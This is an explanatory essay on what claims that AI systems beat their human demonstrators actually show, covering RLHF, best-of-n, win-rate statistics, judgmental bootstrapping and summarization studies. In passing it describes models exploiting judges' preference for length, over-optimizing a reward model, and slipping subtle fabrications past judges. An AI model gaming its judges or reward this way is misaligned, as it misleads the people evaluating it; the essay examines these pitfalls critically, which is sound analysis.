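# What claims that AI outperforms its human demonstrators actually establish

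## What does it mean to say that an AI beat its demonstrators?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes report that a system outperformed its demonstrators, the people whose recorded work (an answer, a summary, a game) it learned to imitate. The result seems odd because we expect a copy to be no better than the original. It also seems important because it suggests that a machine learning from people is not limited by their skill. How much the result establishes depends on how the researchers trained the system, whom they compared it with and how they measured performance.

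### From a human answer to a trained model

Many of these systems are language models, programs that produce text piece by piece after training on a large body of existing writing. Suppose a company wants a model that answers everyday questions, such as why bread goes stale. It pays a contractor to look up the answer and write a paragraph. The contractor spends fifteen minutes on it and writes that the starch in bread slowly crystallizes, which makes the crumb firm. That paragraph is a demonstration. The company collects several thousand demonstrations and adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the words in them. This method, called behavior cloning, trains a model to reproduce what demonstrators did with no other signal of quality, so a careless paragraph counts as much as a careful one.

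To get a signal of quality, the company has the cloned model write two answers to the bread question and shows both to a judge. A judge is a person or another model that decides which of two outputs is better or scores a single output. One answer gives drying as the only cause. The other explains the role of starch and adds that a refrigerator speeds up the process. The judge picks the second answer, and the company records the comparison. Judging an answer is easier than writing one, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, treats as a core reason why they work. But the verdict is only relative and, as Lambert points out, the judge may choose a wrong answer because the other was worse.

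With thousands of comparisons in hand, the company trains a reward model, a program that reads a question and an answer and returns a number predicting which output judges will prefer. In the version that Nakano, Hilton and colleagues built for *WebGPT* (2021), a question-answering system from the company OpenAI, the gap between two rewards fixes the predicted chance that judges prefer answer A to answer B:

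chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

The company can now train the model further. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Alternatively, the company can leave the model as it is, have it write 64 answers to the bread question and keep the one with the highest reward. This method is called best-of-n, where n is the number of answers. Under both methods, the judges' preferences shape the output along with the demonstrators' examples. This matters for the headline because Nakano and colleagues did not expect imitation alone to make a model better than its demonstrators, though they allowed that it might do so by making the model less erratic than they are.

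The company then tests the system on questions that were not used in training. For each question, judges see the system's answer and a person's and choose the one they prefer. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which they choose the system's answer.

### Three claims under one headline

Every such test needs a reference, a human-made output that serves as the standard, and the people who produce these references differ a great deal. "AI outperforms humans" can mean that the system beat the people who made its training data, references found elsewhere (such as forum posts), or outside experts who had no part in teaching it.

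WebGPT shows how much the first two can differ. Judges preferred its answers to those of its demonstrators 56% of the time and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. Both tests used the same system, but the human writers, the judges and the judges' instructions were different. Demonstrators are paid to write to a set of criteria, which the judges may share, while someone answering a stranger on Reddit is unpaid, isn't given those criteria and may be trying to be funny.

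The two claims can also overlap. In its 2020 research on summarization, OpenAI first trained models to imitate the short summaries that Reddit users had attached to their own posts, and later used those summaries as references in the test. The posters were therefore demonstrators, though nobody had hired them for that. OpenAI's models beat the references, but the company wrote that the models had "likely not reached human-level performance", because better human summaries were possible.

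A claim that a model beat outside experts is more ambitious. OpenAI reported in its product announcement *Introducing GPT‑5.2* that the model outperformed industry professionals on GDPval, a test made of work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals presumably set a higher bar than forum posters, but beating them is not evidence that a model surpassed its own demonstrators. With recent models, it may also be hard to say who the demonstrators were. According to Lambert, examples written by stronger models have largely replaced human-written ones in the imitation stage of training.

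A study's human baseline is the measured performance of whichever people it used, and the word "human" in a headline refers only to that baseline.

### Reading a win rate

Judges often call a comparison a tie, and researchers have to decide what to do with it. The usual rule, which Nakano and colleagues followed, gives each side half a point:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / all comparisons

Other rules are in use. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), for instance, had each pair judged twice with the order swapped, discarded pairs on which the verdicts disagreed, and credited only outright wins. The choice of rule can change the win rate substantially. If the AI wins 138 of 300 comparisons, ties 60 and loses 102, its win rate is 46% when only outright wins count and 56% when each tie counts as half a win.

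| How ties count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | (138 + 30) / 300 | 56% |
| Not as wins, but still in the total | 138 / 300 | 46% |
| Left out altogether | 138 / 240 | 57.5% |
| As wins ("wins or ties") | 198 / 300 | 66% |

The GPT‑5.2 claim used the most generous of these rules. OpenAI reported that the model "beats or ties" professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, so the professionals' work won the other 29.1%. The model therefore won more often than it lost if ties made up less than 41.8% of comparisons, which may well have been the case. But the 70.9% figure does not measure the same thing as WebGPT's 56%.

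If there are no ties, a 56% win rate means 14 wins for every 11 losses. Someone choosing between the two answers unseen would do slightly better to take the machine's, but would often be wrong. On the reward scale described above, 56% corresponds to a lead of about a quarter of a point.

A lead that small may also be luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to check, which treats the test questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. Take 300 comparisons without ties, of which the AI wins 168, or 56%. The standard error, which measures how far the result would typically wander from one draw to the next, is the square root of (win rate × loss rate / number of comparisons):

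√(0.56 × 0.44 / 300) ≈ 0.0287, or 2.87 percentage points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from 50.4% to 61.6%. Intervals built this way contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. This interval barely excludes 50%. If the AI had won 56 of 100 comparisons, the interval would have run from 46% to 66%, and the study could not have ruled out that judges prefer the human answers.

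Counting ties as half-points makes scores less spread out, so the simple formula gives an interval that is slightly too wide. For the 138 wins and 60 ties in the table, the exact calculation gives 51.0% to 61.0%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends an alternative formula, the Wilson interval, because it behaves better when win rates are close to 0 or 100%. Here it gives 50.3% to 61.5%, almost the same as the simple formula.

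Grouping is a more serious problem. If the 300 verdicts came from 100 questions with three judges each, verdicts on the same pair of answers would tend to agree, so the study would contain less information than 300 independent verdicts. Miller found that accounting for grouping multiplied the standard error by between 1.1 and just over 3 on three language tests with related questions. Doubling the standard error in the bread company's study would widen the interval to between 45% and 67%, and the lead over the demonstrators would no longer be distinguishable from chance.

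The same arithmetic applies to claims of human parity, meaning that AI and human outputs are of equal quality. Researchers often infer parity from a test that found no difference, but failing to find a difference is a much weaker result than finding that there is none. If 100 comparisons give an interval from 46% to 66% for the AI's win rate, the data are compatible with a small human lead and also with the AI winning two times out of three.

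Even a precise win rate measures only how often judges preferred an output, not how much better it was. Suppose a careful grader marks both sets of answers out of ten, and the AI's answer is one point better in 56 of 100 cases and three points worse in the other 44. The AI's win rate is 56%, but its average mark is about three-quarters of a point lower than the human one. Judges often record the size of the gap, but researchers then discard it. In *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere let annotators choose between "much better" and "slightly better" but merged the two when computing win rates. Its researchers had checked that using the full scale left the ranking of models unchanged. That is a fair defense when comparing only models, but it is less reassuring when comparing a model with a person, whose mistakes may be quite different in size.

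### From a preference to a conclusion

People who cite a win rate usually want to conclude something larger than that some judges preferred some answers. Written out, the path from the test result to the strongest conclusion looks like this:

1. On these questions, these judges preferred the AI's output more often than the human reference.
2. Judges like these would do the same on other questions of the same kind.
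3. The AI's output was better work, and not just more to the judges' taste.
4. The AI is more skilled at the task than the people it competed with.
5. The AI is more reliable than they are.

The confidence interval helps extend a result from the test's questions to the larger pool of similar questions, provided that the test's questions resemble a random draw from that pool. The US standards agency NIST, in *New Report* (2026), separates accuracy on a test's own questions from accuracy on the larger pool. Estimating the second requires a wider interval, and NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly on the test but not on the larger pool.

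A win rate shows how often judges preferred the model's outputs, but concluding that those outputs are better requires separate evidence about the judges. This is a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If judges favor long answers, a model trained on their choices will write long answers and win. Researchers can supplement the win rate with length control, a statistical adjustment that estimates what the rate would be if both outputs were equally long, and with fact-checking by specialists.

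A better output does not by itself establish greater skill, because it is one performance under particular conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, the possession of an ability, from performance, its successful display. The distinction applies to both the AI and its demonstrators. The contractor who gave the bread question fifteen minutes might have written a better paragraph in an hour, and other contractors might have written a better one in ten minutes. A claim about skill therefore needs evidence about who the people were and how their results change under different conditions. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, advises that human baselines should themselves be statistically robust. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman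 Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined tests of language understanding and argued that the "superhuman" claims of the time were poorly grounded. It called for evaluators to publish how many people answered each item, what training they had received, and every individual answer, so that readers could see the gap between the best and worst respondents.

Reliability is how rarely a system fails badly across all the cases it will meet, including rare and hostile ones. A few hundred ordinary questions may include none of these, and a win rate counts a disastrous answer the same as any other loss. Supporting a claim of reliability requires counting serious failures, by both the AI and people, on a set of cases that includes unusual ones.

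Supplying a study for each step may still not be enough. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that sound inferences form a chain only if each one starts from the conclusion of the one before. One study might show that a model writes better answers than contractors do, and another that lawyers using a product built on that model make few errors. Both concern "the model", but the second tested a product with human review added, on different work. It may be good evidence for using the product, but it doesn't show that the model's win over the contractors means the model is reliable. In a real case Reynolds gives, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because the tools drew their answers from retrieved documents. When researchers later tested such tools, they found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

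## How can a model trained on human examples do better than the people who made them?

Nakano and colleagues allowed that a model might beat its demonstrators by imitation alone if it was less erratic than they were. Psychologists had measured this effect half a century earlier, using imitations simple enough that a person could work out their predictions by hand. Imitation explains only some of the wins that developers report. Others depend on information that is not in the demonstrations, either judges' opinions of the model's own outputs or an outside score such as the result of a game.

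### A formula that beat the clinicians it copied

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed the work of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using a personality questionnaire. Each of the 861 patients had 11 questionnaire scores. The clinicians looked at these and placed each patient on a scale from least to most psychotic. For each clinician, Goldberg then found the weights that came closest to reproducing that clinician's ratings:

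predicted rating = constant + weight 1 × score 1 + … + weight 11 × score 11

Goldberg set the weights to match the clinicians' judgments, not the patients' real diagnoses. The clinicians were demonstrators, and the fitting was a simple form of behavior cloning.

When Goldberg checked both against the diagnoses, 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they copied. The margin was small. The average clinician's judgments had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average formula's had 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Testing on new patients made little difference, as formulas built from a seventh of the cases were still more accurate than 79% of the clinicians on the rest.

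Goldberg's explanation was that clinicians get bored, tired and distracted, so they may rate the same profile differently on different days. A formula always gives the same rating. An equation from earlier research on judgment makes the trade-off precise:

clinician's accuracy = knowledge × predictability × consistency + what the formula misses

formula's accuracy = knowledge × predictability

Knowledge is how closely the clinician's formula agrees with the best possible formula. Predictability is how well that best formula predicts the diagnoses, and consistency is how closely the clinician's ratings follow the clinician's own formula. The averages were 0.68, 0.46 and 0.77, which multiply to 0.24. Valid insight that a weighted sum could not express added about 0.05, for a total close to the measured 0.28. Without the consistency term, the product is 0.31. Replacing the clinician with the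 formula therefore gained about 0.07 by removing inconsistency and lost about 0.05 by removing that insight.

*The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (Chignell, Chung and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model does better than people if their judgments vary mostly because they are inconsistent, but worse if their judgments vary because they know something accurate about unusual cases. In *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, Armstrong (2001) gives the example of a racehorse's broken leg, which a spectator might notice but a formula without that variable would leave out. Armstrong knew of no study in which this had caused serious trouble. But a study like Goldberg's could hardly have detected it, because the clinicians saw only the 11 scores that the formulas also used, and every patient had a clear diagnosis.

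Later studies mostly agree with Goldberg's. Armstrong counted 11 comparisons, in which the formulas did better than the people in eight, equally well in two and worse in one. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 52 tasks and found that the formulas did better in 42, with an average gain of 0.07 in correlation. The gain was 0.12 for novices and only 0.03 for experts, and the gain for experts could easily be due to chance. When they corrected for measurement error in a subset of the studies, the overall gain grew and the pattern by expertise changed, so they drew no firm conclusion about whether expertise matters.

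Replacing a person with a formula fitted to that person's judgments is called judgmental bootstrapping, because experts seemed to be lifting themselves by their own bootstraps. Dawes, the psychologist who coined the term, also found a reason to doubt that the formulas had captured much expertise. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared the formulas' weights with random weights, fixing only whether each fact should count for or against. It also tested a version that gave every fact equal weight. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome.

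| Task | People | Formula copying them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, predicted by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, predicted by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of ellipses under an invented rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

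Random weights did about as well as the copied ones, and equal weights did better in every task. The people contributed by choosing which facts to consider and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Given those choices, almost any consistent way of adding up the facts would have beaten the people in most of these tasks. So when a copy outperforms its demonstrator, that is weak evidence that it has learned what makes the demonstrator an expert.

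It also matters which demonstrator the copy beats. Goldberg's typical formula was more accurate than the clinician it was fitted to, but much less accurate than the best of the 29, who reached 0.39. Averaging all 29 clinicians' ratings gave 0.35, which was also better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to those averaged ratings was no more accurate than the averages themselves, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

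### Errors that cancel and errors that survive

A small example shows why combining people helps. Suppose three judges must each say which of two answers is correct. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The majority is right 64.8% of the time, although no member does better than 60%. With five such judges, the majority is right 68.3% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

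This result depends on the judges making their errors independently. If all three learned from the same faulty textbook and get the same questions wrong, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single judge, and adding a thousand more judges who learned from that textbook does not improve that figure. Voting can also lower accuracy. On questions where each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three independent judges is right 35.2% of the time.

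Armstrong describes an early case of shared error. In a study published in 1917, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the eventual crop. They largely agreed with one another, and a formula could closely reproduce their ratings. But the formula was only weakly related to the actual yield, because the experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear. Averaging or copying their ratings could not have revealed the mistake.

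### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Training one model on many people's work can have the same effect as a vote. For example, a chess position might occur in 100 recorded games, where the player finds the best move in 45, makes one blunder in 30, and makes a different blunder in 25. A model that imitates these games well assigns the three moves probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%. A program that picks moves at random with those probabilities will blunder as often as the players did.

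The program can instead favor the likelier moves, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly. The program raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, the best move's probability stays at 45%. It rises to 57% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1, and at 0.001 the program plays the move practically every time. This works as long as more players chose the best move than any single blunder, even if fewer than half chose it.

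*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this is enough to beat every player in the training data. The researchers took games from Lichess, a free chess site, and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models learned only from the text of the games, without seeing a board or being given the rules. A model forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

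At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at roughly 1500. Another estimate in the paper puts the first model nearer 1450, but under the standard rating formula even that 450-point lead means scoring about 93% of the points against a 1000-rated opponent. Neither model outperformed the players it was trained on when it chose moves using its original probabilities.

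Much of the improvement came from a limited number of positions. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and estimated how lowering the temperature changed its chance of winning from each position. The average gain was about two percentage points, but in some positions it was more than five. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious mistake. If different players blunder in different places, the most popular move in a position is usually not a blunder.

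The researchers also proved when such a result is possible. Their standard was stricter than Goldberg's because the model had to score higher on average than the best single expert in its training data. They assumed unlimited data, a model able to fit any pattern, and experts who all face the same situations and contribute equally to each. Under these assumptions, a model that copies the mixture of experts exactly will match the average of their scores, so it cannot beat the best expert. Lowering the temperature far enough lets the model beat the best expert if and only if always choosing the most probable output would.

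Zhang and colleagues proved that this condition holds in two simple cases. In one, a single expert is right except for occasional, completely random errors. In the other, each expert is perfect in one area and guesses at random elsewhere, and the test covers more than one area. Real chess players' mistakes are not completely random, so the theorem shows that the effect is possible but doesn't guarantee it for any particular group of people.

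The third chess model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed 1500 at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Stronger players may share their remaining weaknesses. In support, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the 1500 data than in the other two datasets, though this measure covers mainly openings and endgames because most middlegame positions occur only once. Another possible explanation is that a small model may not be able to play much better than 1500 from move text without a board, since all three models ended up near or below that rating.

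### Combining what different people know

People differ in what they know as well as in the mistakes they make, and a model that imitates them can benefit from both differences. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied differences in knowledge in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts who wrote short paragraphs about a fictional world. The researchers controlled exactly what each expert knew. They also invented the names in the world, so a language model could learn the facts only from these experts.

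The first experiment tested averaging, which the paper calls skill denoising. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had a plausible false answer for each of the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. Averaging worked because the experts who knew a fact all gave the same answer, while the false answers were spread over many names. If there had been only two possible answers, a vote among experts who were right 20% of the time would have done terribly.

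Averaging fails when nonexperts share a misconception. A model can still learn the right answer if the people who know a subject write about it more than the people who don't, an effect that Abreu and colleagues call skill selection. In their simulation, experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts could together teach a model nearly all of them, if there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. Skill selection drops the assumption, used in the impossibility proof, that every expert contributes equally on every subject. But the condition it requires may fail in practice, because people with mistaken ideas about medicine may well write more about it on the open internet than doctors do.

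In skill generalization, no single expert knows the answer. For example, one expert might know who composed an opera and another might know where that composer was born, but neither knows both facts, so neither can say where the opera's composer was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model on single facts and on two-step facts that individual experts knew, then asked it about combinations that no expert knew. It got 34% right, against 20% for a simple guessing strategy. The score rose to 37% when the experts phrased their facts in more varied ways, and above 60% when the model could write out the intermediate step. The researchers note that writing out the step turns the problem back into skill selection, since some expert knows each step.

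All three effects require varied experts, who make different mistakes, know different subjects or together supply many examples of how facts combine. None of the effects involves discovering a skill absent from the examples, which Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover. Zhang and colleagues report finding no evidence of novel reasoning in their chess models, only the removal of errors. A model that outperforms its demonstrators by averaging makes fewer slips than they do, but where most of them share a mistake, it will make that mistake more consistently.

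### Choosing the best of many attempts

Judges' preferences offer another way past the demonstrators, and best-of-n is the simplest way to use them.

Suppose a developer has kept the highest-scoring of n answers, and the model then writes one more. All n + 1 answers were equally likely to come out on top, so, ignoring ties, the new one has the highest score with probability 1/(n + 1). Otherwise the kept answer beats it:

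chance that the best of n beats a fresh answer = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

This gives 80% for n = 4, 94.1% for n = 16 and 98.5% for n = 64. These percentages don't depend on the quality of the selector, so with n = 64, a program that scored answers by counting commas would also rank its pick above a fresh answer 98.5% of the time.

Human preferences are the real test of whether the selected answers are better. Nakano and colleagues asked people to compare the best of 64 answers from their largest cloned model with single answers from the same model, and people preferred the selected answer 68% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about three-quarters of a point on the reward scale. This is lower than the 98.5% of comparisons in which the selected answer would score higher, because people will often choose the other answer when the scores are close, and because the reward model's scores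 may not match what people like. A second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, predicted the human preferences well, which suggests that the selected answers had not yet moved far from what people like, as can happen when developers optimize too hard for reward.

A model can outperform its demonstrators by generating many answers and having a reward model select the best. If 5% of its answers are excellent, the chance that 64 attempts include at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, though the reward model still has to recognize it. The contractor who explained stale bread submitted only one paragraph. Comparing a person's only attempt with the best of 64 is weak evidence of which is better at writing an answer, although a customer who wants the best answer may not care how many drafts the model discarded.

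Reinforcement learning with the same reward model needs only one attempt per question, but it helped less than best-of-n. People preferred the resulting model to the cloned one 58% of the time, and combining it with best-of-n added little to best-of-n alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-n did better, including that repeated attempts let the system visit more websites and then judge what it found.

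In the same study, adjusting the sampling temperature and the length of training on demonstrations closed much of the gap initially seen between imitation and reinforcement learning. A researcher who skipped this tuning could easily credit human feedback with an improvement that better-tuned imitation would have produced.

Learning from judges can correct a mistake that every demonstrator makes, which averaging cannot, but only if the judges notice it. Nakano and colleagues report that their judges had trouble spotting subtle fabrications. If two answers differ only in an invented detail that looks real, the judges have no reason to prefer the true answer, so their choices don't train the model to write it. The model improves only in the aspects of quality that judges can see in the time they have.

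### Learning from results

Training on an outside score, such as the results of games, can correct mistakes that demonstrators and judges share. Suppose 1,000 games reach the same chess position. In 900 of them the player captures a pawn and goes on to win 40% of the time. In the other 100 the player leaves the pawn alone and wins 60% of the time. A model that imitates the players exactly wins 42% of its games from there. Lowering the temperature makes it capture every time, which reduces its win rate to 40%. A model that learns from the results can discover that leaving the pawn alone is better.

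That conclusion is justified only if the players who left the pawn alone were not simply stronger. A system that learns from recorded games has to separate the value of a move from the skill of the people who chose it. Zhang and colleagues note that methods for improving on recorded behavior need a score for what happened and can be unstable to train. The training data for their own chess models included the result at the end of each game, but only as more text to predict. A system can also avoid the limits of recorded games by learning from games against itself, as the chess program AlphaZero did when it surpassed earlier champion programs.

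Goldberg's study allows a direct comparison between copying people and learning from results. The formulas that copied the clinicians averaged 0.31, and the best clinician reached 0.39. A formula fitted to the patients' real diagnoses reached 0.46, higher than any clinician in the study. It used the same 11 scores and the same kind of weighted sum as the copies, so the improvement came from fitting it to the diagnoses.

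A chess result measures everything a player is trying to achieve in a game, but most professional work has no such score. The graduate admissions studies that Dawes reviewed used first-year grades or faculty ratings as the outcome, which Dawes conceded were short-term measures. An admissions committee might care more about who will be a good psychologist in 20 years, but collecting that data would take 20 years. A formula fitted to first-year grades gets better at choosing students who earn them, which helps with the committee's larger aim only to the extent that those students also become good psychologists.

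## Whose summaries did the summarization models beat?

Unlike a chess game, a summary has no final result, so the claim that a model summarizes better than people depends on who wrote the human summaries and who judged them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI research mentioned earlier, reported that hired judges preferred summaries of Reddit posts by its trained models to the posters' own. Later researchers hired people to write summaries for the test, and the results were much less favorable to the models.

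### Reddit posters and hired judges

People who write long Reddit posts often add a short summary labeled "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues kept about 123,000 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). About two-thirds of the posts concerned relationships. The people who wrote these posts were the study's demonstrators. They were unpaid, wrote for other Reddit users, and had no instructions about what a good summary should contain.

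The judges worked under very different conditions from the posters. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison. The researchers judged some summaries themselves and used these to train the contractors, answered the contractors' questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On one set of comparisons, the contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The contractors were therefore applying the researchers' idea of quality, which was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can't read it. A poster has less reason to meet that standard, because the full post is on the same page.

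One published example shows how this can matter. A 20-year-old asked for tips before a first date at the beach, and his own summary said he was "terrified". His post said only that he was nervous, excited and a bit scared. The model trained with RLHF wrote that he was a bit nervous and excited. The man presumably knew how he felt, but a judge who had only the post could reasonably call "terrified" an exaggeration. Judges rated accuracy on a seven-point scale, and their instructions capped the score at 5 for any summary that added something not in the post, however small.

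After behavior cloning on the posters' summaries, the researchers trained two models further with RLHF, using about 65,000 comparisons. The smaller RLHF model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), beat the posters' summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only by behavior cloning, beat them 43% of the time.

The cloned model lost to its demonstrators even though it always chose the most likely next token, the same setting that let the chess models outplay their teachers. One possible reason is that many chess players will choose the same good move, whereas people summarizing the same post would rarely choose the same words. In this study, the models beat the posters only after training on the judges' preferences.

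The larger RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, won 70% of comparisons, but some of that came from length. The judges tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write close to the limit. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted an equation to the judges' choices:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + c × log(length of A / length of B)

The "strength" terms measure how good each system's summaries are apart from their length, and c measures how much judges favor longer ones. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term, and the win rate falls to about 65%. On the reward scale described earlier, which is also in log-odds, the model's lead falls from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounted for roughly a quarter of it.

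Judges also rated summaries for accuracy, coverage of the important information, coherence and overall quality. The larger RLHF model's summaries received full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' summaries and 20% for those of a cloned model of the same size. The RLHF models beat the cloned ones on all four scales, especially coverage, which was also closely correlated with overall quality. The RLHF models still wrote some inaccurate summaries.

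So the models did write summaries that better met the researchers' standard, and length explains only part of their lead. But the people they beat had never been asked to meet that standard. The project paid for thousands of hours of judging summaries and none of writing better demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a fair comparison with imitation would have required a similar amount of time on high-quality demonstrations, which they considered too expensive. We therefore can't tell from the study whether RLHF would have beaten a model that imitated trained, paid writers, or whether either model would have beaten the writers themselves.

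### News highlights that lost to the article's opening

The same judges also rated summaries of articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, a standard test set for summarization. Its reference summaries are the bullet-point "highlights" that the two websites published alongside their articles. On average, the judges gave the highlights 5.54 out of 7, and gave 6.23 to summaries that just copied the first three sentences of the article.

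People also wrote those three opening sentences, so the result can't mean that people are bad at summarizing news. Length explains much of the lead, since the openings averaged 475 characters and the highlights 314. The researchers estimated that openings of 314 characters would have scored 5.68, which removes about four-fifths of the lead.

The researchers then checked 143 cases themselves. The judges had favored the opening by three points or more in 20 of them, and the highlights by a similar margin in only seven. In 13 of those 20, the highlights left out a key point of the article, and in 10 they added information that wasn't in it, so at least three had both faults. Excluding the 20 cases would have improved the highlights' relative score by about half a point.

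Stiennon and colleagues found a plausible explanation for the omissions. The websites often wrote highlights for readers who had already seen the headline, but the test collection leaves headlines out, so a highlight that sensibly avoids repeating the headline is incomplete in the test. The researchers concluded that treating these highlights as reference summaries may be a mistake. Beating text written for a different purpose is weak evidence that a model summarizes better than a journalist would.

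### Freelancers with fifteen minutes per article

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this problem by commissioning new summaries. They hired six freelancers who had experience writing blog posts, website introductions or product descriptions and had done well in a trial round. The freelancers summarized news articles in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. The researchers paid $4 per article and estimated that each took 12 to 15 minutes, which works out to $16 to $20 an hour.

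The model was Instruct Davinci, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. It tended to exceed word limits, so the researchers asked for 25 words in order to get about 50. Crowd workers then rated summaries from each source:

| Source of the summaries | Faithful to the article | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
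| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The model was far ahead of the original references, but most of that lead disappeared when it was compared with freelancers paid to do the task. In a separate test, six judges compared 100 pairs of freelancer and model summaries, and overall they preferred the two equally often.

This apparent human parity is an average over judges who hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual judges had fairly stable preferences, some for the freelancers and some for the model, and these balanced out. The summaries did differ in style. When the model copied from an article, it copied about 12 words in a row on average, compared with two for the freelancers. One judge, who had also been one of the freelancers, wrote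 summaries largely in their own words but preferred the model's 57% of the time.

The even split is less useful to a newsletter editor than it sounds, because readers with consistent tastes might clearly prefer one style. It also applies only to these six freelancers working at this speed. The study didn't test news editors, or the same six people with an hour per article.

### References that were called human

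In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) drew a much stronger conclusion from a test that included newer models, arguing that most conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary. They compared human summaries with those of three OpenAI models, including GPT-4, on five tasks, and judges preferred the models' summaries on all five.

Their source texts were new, which reduced the risk that the models had seen them in training. But they mostly obtained the human summaries the way the older test collections had, and these summaries included the kind of news highlights that Stiennon and colleagues had criticized. To get Chinese summaries of English articles, they ran the English reference summaries through Google Translate and had one graduate student correct the result. Each task had 50 texts and two graduate students as judges.

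Annotators also counted the sentences in each set that contained a hallucination, meaning they contradicted the source or added something that wasn't in it. The last column shows what share of the hallucinations in the human summaries were additions.

| Task | GPT-4 | Human references | Additions among the human ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One news article | 8 | 13 | 62% |
| Several news articles | 5 | 62 | 73% |
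| English article, Chinese summary | 16 | 15 | 33% |
| Dialogue | 5 | 15 | 53% |
| Computer code | 9 | 46 | 89% |

The human references had 151 hallucinations in total and GPT-4 had 43. The percentages imply that about 107 of the human ones were additions and 44 were contradictions, compared with about 17 and 26 for GPT-4. GPT-4 had fewer of both, but additions make up more than four-fifths of the difference. An addition may be false, or it may be something true that the writer knew from elsewhere, such as what a program is for. Both count as hallucinations, so the totals don't show that the human summaries contained three and a half times as many false statements as GPT-4's.

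### Whole books

The year after the Reddit study, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied similar methods to whole novels and other books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They used a model with 175 billion parameters, about 26 times as many as the largest RLHF model in the Reddit study. It could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so it summarized short sections, then groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book.

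This also made the training affordable, because hired workers wrote demonstrations and compared outputs for one piece of the process at a time, without reading the book. The researchers estimated that collecting training data from people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

The final summaries matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of the books. They often left out important details or missed the broader context. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the researchers published the best-rated of six summaries by the RLHF model and the best-rated of two by people. The human summary followed Obama from high school through law school, marriage and the Senate to the presidency. The model's summary began with the 2008 election, even though it was selected from three times as many attempts.

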